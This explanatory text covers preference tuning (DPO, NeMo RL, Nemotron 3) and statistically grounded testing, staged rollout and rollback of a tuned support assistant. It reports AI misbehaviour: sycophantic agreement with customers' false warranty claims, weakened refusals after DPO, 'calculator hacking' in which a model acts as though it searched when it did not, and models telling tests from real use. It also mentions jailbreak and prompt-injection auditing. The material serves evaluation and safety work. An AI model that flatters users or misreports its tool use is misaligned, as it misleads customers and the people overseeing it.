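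In the simplest example in *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The team also tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests. The model wrote pairs of answers to such requests, and DPO trained it to prefer the better answer in each pair. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

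In most of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO mainly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Some of the probability it took from refusals went to harmful answers, even though the labels never favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. This differs from sycophancy or the overuse of lists, where the labels or the reward favour the unwanted behaviour.

The researchers traced the effect to pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations. When they scored the pairs for this similarity and removed the most similar ones, the refusal rate fell much less. Developers can run the same check before training, though they lose some data by filtering. The result also suggests that pairs of nearly identical answers, which an annotator might consider careful and precise comparisons, can be the most dangerous to train on.

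### Whether NeMo's settings help

The obvious setting to adjust is the KL penalty, β. In NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/dpo*, it defaults to 0.05, and NVIDIA suggests raising it to between 0.1 and 0.3 if training becomes unstable. The default constrains the model only loosely. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, where annotators preferred the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the exact solution raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 99.9% with β = 0.05, but only to 49% with β = 0.3. Real runs stop well before the exact solution (NVIDIA's default is 500 steps), but the comparison shows roughly how much each value lets the model change.

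The setting doesn't directly restrain answer C, despite its full name, `reference_policy_kl_penalty`. A true KL penalty uses answers sampled from the current policy, so it would reflect C becoming common. The DPO loss contains only the two answers in the file. β determines how wide the gap between their log-ratios must be before training largely stops widening it. For the loss to assign a 95% probability to A being preferred over B, the gap has to reach $\ln 19/\beta$, which is about 59 with β = 0.05 and 10 with β = 0.3. A higher β therefore makes the fault milder, because training stops pushing the two answers apart sooner.

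NeMo RL can also add an ordinary supervised loss on the winning answer, with a weight called `dpo.sft_loss_weight`. The total for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\log \pi(y_w\mid x),$$

where $w$ is that weight. This is the term that penalises a model for giving A less often. With $w = 0.1$, the value in one of NVIDIA's sample commands, the total loss in the example is 0.77 before training, 0.57 for the intended result and 0.72 for the unintended one. Training now has a reason to prefer the intended model, but the dangerous one still has a lower loss than the model it started from. With $w = 0.2$, the three totals are 0.85, 0.59 and 0.88, so the dangerous model is finally worse than no training at all. The threshold depends on the invented probabilities, but a small weight can clearly be too small.

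NVIDIA's current guide lists the setting without claiming that it helps. Its older technical report on Nemotron-4 340B (2024) describes two problems with DPO. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell steadily during training, even when the chosen answers were good, and long training improved scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others. NVIDIA added the supervised loss to reduce these problems, and also designed a variant of DPO that accounts for how much better the chosen answer is. The report doesn't show how much the supervised loss alone contributed to the final model's quality.

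Better evidence comes from outside NVIDIA. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of test problems with the supervised term included in training, compared with 61.8% with standard DPO. The difference is large, but every preferred solution in their data had reached the right answer, so imitating it was nearly always a good idea. For refusals, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with overly similar responses worked better than adding the supervised term.

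The supervised term also trains the model to copy the whole winning answer, including any jargon or flattery in it. Standard DPO partly avoids this because a flaw that appears in both answers roughly cancels out.

GRPO is less prone to the original fault because, if answer C became common, the policy would soon generate it during training and the judge would score it. This helps only if the judge scores C accurately. A judge biased toward reassuring answers might give C a high score, and GRPO would then make C even more common.

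### What NVIDIA reports about Nemotron 3

NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, the published recipe for the reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3 Nano, includes all three kinds of training: RLVR in seven environments, RLHF with the generative judge, and DPO to reduce tool hallucination. (A model hallucinates a tool when it acts as though it could call one it doesn't have.)

For RLVR, NVIDIA trained on all the environments at the same time. According to its technical report, training on one environment alone often did lasting damage to performance elsewhere. This resembles the drop in InstructGPT's reading scores, except that here a program checked the rewards. Even a perfectly accurate reward for one skill doesn't measure the others, so mixing the environments helps by rewarding the model for keeping those skills too.

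The judge compares two answers at a time, so the number of possible comparisons rises quickly as groups grow. With 16 answers to a prompt, comparing every pair would take 120 judgements. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. Each answer appears once in first place and once in second, so a judge that always favours the first position helps and harms every answer equally. However, an answer's score then depends on its two neighbours, so a mediocre answer can score well if both neighbours are terrible.

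NVIDIA also adjusted each answer's reward for its length relative to the other answers in its group, and gave a bonus for brevity only to answers that the judge had also rated highly. Like the condition that Han and colleagues proposed for heart reactions, this prevents a model from making up for poor quality with something easier. NVIDIA says that its length method made the model about 30% less verbose during training with no loss of accuracy. The method doesn't penalise padding that all the answers in a group share, although over time any slightly shorter answer should gain reward.

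NVIDIA made these measurements on its own model, and they mostly concern length and accuracy. They don't show whether the judge introduced other habits, since a shorter answer can be just as flattering. NVIDIA's openness would let an outside group test this by training two copies of a small model with the same prompts and settings, one with the judge's reward and one without, and giving both the same sycophancy test. Razin's team did something similar when it trained a public model with a standard method and measured the effect on refusals.

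The later Nemotron models use more elaborate training. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used 21 verifiers and 37 datasets and generated about 1.2 million attempts at tasks. The recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra has stages for RLVR, for training specialist teachers and for distilling those teachers into one student. In this distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher would have assigned. If a teacher has picked up a quirk from its judge, the student is trained on that quirk too. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits could pass from teacher to student through apparently unrelated data when both started from the same weights, as specialist versions of one model often do. A developer copying the recipe would therefore do well to test each teacher for unwanted habits before distilling it.

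## Testing and releasing a preference-tuned update

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances uses DPO to update its customer-support assistant so that it gives clearer instructions. The company trains the model on 5,000 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers a customer rated higher. On pairs held back from training, the new model favours the higher-rated answer more often than the current model does. The company still can't tell from this result whether to release the new model, because customers may have rated some answers higher only for agreeing with them.

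NIST, the US standards institute, published a voluntary risk profile for generative AI in 2024 that advises organisations to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning. It also recommends keeping access to the untuned model, which helps developers work out whether a fault came from the original weights or from the tuning. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own acceptable limits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also has voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

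### Comparing the new model with the current one

The company runs both models with the same system prompt, tools and settings, so only the weights differ. It writes down its limits before seeing any results. The limits in this example are invented.

| Behaviour | Test prompts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions (the target) | Ordinary repair questions | Staff prefer the new answer at least 55% of the time, without knowing which model wrote it |
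| Sycophancy | Customers who are wrong about a product or policy | Rise of less than 4 points |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Less than 4 points worse on either kind |
| Factual accuracy | Questions answered in the manuals | Fall of less than 4 points |
| Style | A sample of recent conversations | Length within 15%; staff review other changes |
| Languages and customer groups | The same tests, scored separately | No group worse by 12 points or more |

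In one sycophancy prompt, a customer wrongly insists that the warranty covers a dishwasher damaged by a burst pipe. The company also needs prompts in which the customer is right, since a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on the false claims. The refusal test pairs a request to bypass a pressure cooker's safety lock with a question about cleaning it. A model that refused both would look safe if the test contained only the dangerous request.

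Language tests can make two faults hard to tell apart. If an answer in Japanese seems rude, the model may have misjudged what is polite or may write poor Japanese. According to an IMDA article (2026), a Professor Lam recommends testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language first, and multilingual performance afterwards.

### How many prompts a test needs

The current model gives sycophantic answers to 8% of the false-claim prompts, and the company wants to detect a rise to 12%. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

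$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the two-sided significance level), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). With $p_1=0.08$ and $p_2=0.12$, $n$ is about 880 prompts per model. A test with only 200 per model would miss this rise nearly three-quarters of the time. To detect a rise from 8% to 10%, the company would need about 3,200 per model.

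Testing the old and new models on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a rise in sycophancy, because a prompt that gets a sycophantic answer from one model often gets one from the other too. Suppose 7% of prompts get a sycophantic answer only from the new model and 3% only from the old one. About 490 prompts are then enough to detect the four-point rise.

Mistakes by an AI judge push the number of prompts needed back up. If the judge catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured rate will rise from 11% to 14% when the true rate rises from 8% to 12%. With independent samples, detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,900 prompts per model.

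A test can also find no significant change without ruling out a serious one. If the current model gives 70 sycophantic answers to 880 prompts and the new one gives 84, the rate rises by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.2. A report that said only "no significant difference" would be misleading, because the company can't rule out the four-point rise it was worried about. NIST warns in *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

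Small groups of customers need their own samples. If a tenth of the company's traffic is in Spanish, a random sample of 880 prompts will contain only about 88 in Spanish. To detect a rise from 8% to 12% in Spanish, the company would need all 880 prompts to be in that language. About 130 prompts per model are enough to detect a rise from 8% to 20%, so the company may settle for catching large problems in small groups, using the looser 12-point limit. Testing by group would still miss harm confined to a few users whom the company hasn't thought to group together, such as the therapy chatbot's gameable users.

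### Twenty tests and one false alarm

With several languages and kinds of refusal, the company ends up with 20 tests. If they are independent and the new model is no different from the old one, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A team that blocked every release that triggered an alarm would block most harmless updates. Knowing this, the team will be tempted to dismiss even a real alarm as chance. Setting limits in advance makes that harder, because the team can't see a 12% sycophancy rate and then decide that 12% is acceptable.

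The company therefore repeats any test that shows a significant worsening, using fresh prompts, and blocks the release if the worsening recurs. A false alarm has at most a 5% chance of recurring, so the chance that any of the 20 tests gives a false alarm twice is about 5%. But a real rise must now also show up twice, which would happen only $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the time with 880 prompts. To keep the chance of detecting it at 80%, the company needs about 1,150 prompts per model in each round.

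It could instead test once at a stricter significance level of 0.25%. That gives the same protection against false alarms, but takes about 1,670 prompts per model on every test. Repeating the test uses fewer prompts on average because most tests don't need a second round.

For sycophancy, refusals and accuracy, the company also requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit. With 1,150 prompts, a model whose sycophancy hasn't changed would meet this requirement about 94% of the time. If all 20 tests had the same requirement and pass rate, a harmless update would pass them all only about 30% of the time, so it makes sense to reserve the requirement for the behaviours that matter most.

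Suppose the new model beats the target for clear instructions but appears worse than the old model on two other tests. In the first, it refuses more harmless requests in French, but a repeat test with fresh prompts shows no difference. In the second, the number of sycophantic answers rises from 92 in 1,150 to 138, and in the repeat test from 95 to 133. Both increases are statistically significant, so the company doesn't release the model.

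Staff then read the training pairs and find many in which a customer preferred an answer that endorsed a false claim. They correct those labels, add pairs in which the preferred answer politely corrects a false claim, and retrain. They test the second candidate on new prompts because they used the old ones to design the fix.

### What NVIDIA's tools check

The company could run most of these comparisons in NeMo Evaluator. According to NVIDIA's *About Evaluating*, it offers automated workflows for more than 100 benchmarks and is suitable for pre-deployment checks and regression testing (looking for behaviour that has become worse). It can generate new answers from a model or score answers the company already has.

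To measure sycophancy, the company can write its own metric. It prepares rows that each contain a customer's claim and the correct fact, then gives an AI judge a rubric for deciding whether the model's answer endorses the claim. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Metrics* explains that Evaluator returns a score for each row and statistics over all the rows. The row scores let the company compare the two models prompt by prompt and split the results by language. NVIDIA recommends developing a metric on a small dataset before running it on a large one, and the small run is a good time to compare the judge's decisions with those of staff.

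Without a sycophancy metric, a model could do well on 100 benchmarks while agreeing with customers about warranties that don't exist.

NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, still in early access, sends a model adversarial prompts to look for security and safety failures. NVIDIA says it tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (hostile instructions inserted into text the model reads), encoding bypasses and unsafe output. *About Auditing Models* describes a workflow in which developers audit the base model, fine-tune it, then audit the tuned model with the same configuration and compare the results. A company updating a deployed model should also audit the version its customers use now, since the base model may differ from it in many ways.

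This comparison is worth running even though the company only wanted clearer instructions, because preference training can weaken refusals that the labels weren't meant to change. But Auditor's documentation doesn't list sycophancy among the failures it detects, and an adversarial scan won't necessarily include a customer who is simply wrong about a warranty.

After release, NeMo Guardrails checks customers' messages and the model's answers against policies the company has configured. NVIDIA's *About Guardrails* gives content safety and topic control as examples of what specialised models can check. If the company doesn't want its assistant to discuss lawsuits, Guardrails can block the topic. NVIDIA's *Improving Content Safety with NemoGuard NIMs* describes a check that blocks harmful, abusive or policy-violating content.

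An answer that agrees with a mistaken customer can pass both checks, since "Yes, you're right, that's covered" is polite, harmless and about kitchen appliances. The company could add a check that compares claims about warranties with the policy. This might stop some wrong answers about warranties, but the model would be just as likely as before to agree with a false claim about cleaning an oven.

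A filter can also hide a regression during testing. Suppose unsafe answers rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the filter blocks 90% of them. Customers would see a rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, which would take about ten times as many prompts to detect as the rise without the filter. The company should test the model with the filter off to see what training changed, and with it on to see what customers will get.

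NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?*, last updated in August 2026, recommends that an audit also cover the fine-tuning data, prompts, guardrails and deployment controls. This company would probably have found the sycophancy problem sooner by reading the 5,000 pairs before training than by running any scan of the finished model.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

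NIST acknowledges that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the size of this problem. The OpenAI team had access to about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an older model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release it did the same for the new model's replies in real use.

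When a behaviour's real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For the kinds of behaviour those prompts cover, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while using the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, close to chance.

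One likely reason is that prompts chosen because an old model failed on them tend to make the next model look better, even if it fails just as often as the old one on other prompts. The appliance company would make the same mistake if it built its tests only from past complaints.

Replaying conversations predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It helped most with the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer than that assumption in 8 cases, but a developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

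The researchers' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

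OpenAI was assessing its own method, but Williams and colleagues froze their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes and reported the hypothesis that failed. They had updated the prediction system after GPT-5.4's release, which makes the test slightly less rigorous. They studied disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tools, so their accuracy figures may not apply to changes in a model's tone.

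Realistic conversations also give a model fewer clues that someone is testing it. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for the replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The appliance company can use this method with its own records, as long as it protects customers' privacy. If the assistant can issue refunds, the replay must not be connected to the live payment system. For coding sessions, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools, using records of the original session, a copy of the code and other real data. Another model that tried to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

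A company without suitable records could use public ones, but its predictions would be less accurate. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, they were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better.

The method can still miss rare failures. At calculator hacking's real rate, testers would need about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can't show how customers adapt to the new model over weeks.

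### Releasing the update gradually

The second candidate passes the tests, and the company gives it to 5% of customers. It randomly assigns customers rather than conversations, so each person deals with only one version. At this stage the company is looking for large or obvious failures, such as an assistant that can't find orders.

Small changes in sycophancy would take much longer to detect in real traffic than in the tests. Suppose the company has 20,000 conversations a week, and customers assert something false in one out of 20. With 5% of the traffic, the new model would handle about 50 of these conversations a week. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 8% to 12% would then take about 11 weeks, even though the old version's comparison group is much larger. With half the traffic, it would take less than two weeks. The company therefore moves to 50% once it has ruled out the large failures,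 and stays there for a few weeks.

The company shouldn't judge the trial by thumbs-up ratings, because it trained the model to earn them. OpenAI's failed review in April 2025 shows the risk of relying on such ratings. Better measures are whether customers return with the same problem within a week, ask for a human, or dispute what the assistant told them. The company should also decide in advance when to look at the results. If it checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

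After the trial, it helps to keep a small group of customers on the old version for a while. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. If a company compares this month's complaints with last month's, it may blame the model for a seasonal change or miss a fault because the month was quiet. Comparing customers on the old and new versions during the same week is fairer.

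Anthropic had this difficulty with its coding tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes three product changes that made the tool worse in March and April. Because they affected different users at different times, they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. None of them changed the model's weights. The appliance company would have the same trouble if it released new weights, a new system prompt and a new returns policy in the same week.

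The company has no standard monitoring procedure to follow yet. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Prompt change, rollback or retraining

If a problem appears after release, the company can change the prompt, restore the old model or train the new one again.

A prompt change takes minutes and suits a small, well-understood fault, such as too many exclamation marks, but it can also cause a regression. One of Anthropic's three changes was a system-prompt instruction telling Claude to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3%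 drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

If the company's assistant is telling people they have warranty cover when they don't, rolling back the update is safer than instructing the assistant to be more careful. Customers are losing money, and the company can restore the old version without first understanding the cause. NIST advises organisations to decide in advance what would lead them to deactivate a system. The company might, for example, roll back if staff confirm three false promises of cover in a day.

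A rollback works only if the company has kept everything the old version needs, including the checkpoint, system prompt, tool definitions, Guardrails configuration and enough server capacity to run it. Staff should practise the switch before the release. Restoring the old model doesn't undo promises in the new model's replies, so the company also has to find and contact the affected customers. It should label any ratings from the faulty period, because the next update may otherwise be trained on customers' approval of wrong answers.

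Retraining is the right choice when the labels or the reward caused the fault and the company wants to keep the clearer instructions. It's also the slowest option, because every retrained model has to go through the tests again. The old version can stay in service until a retrained model passes.
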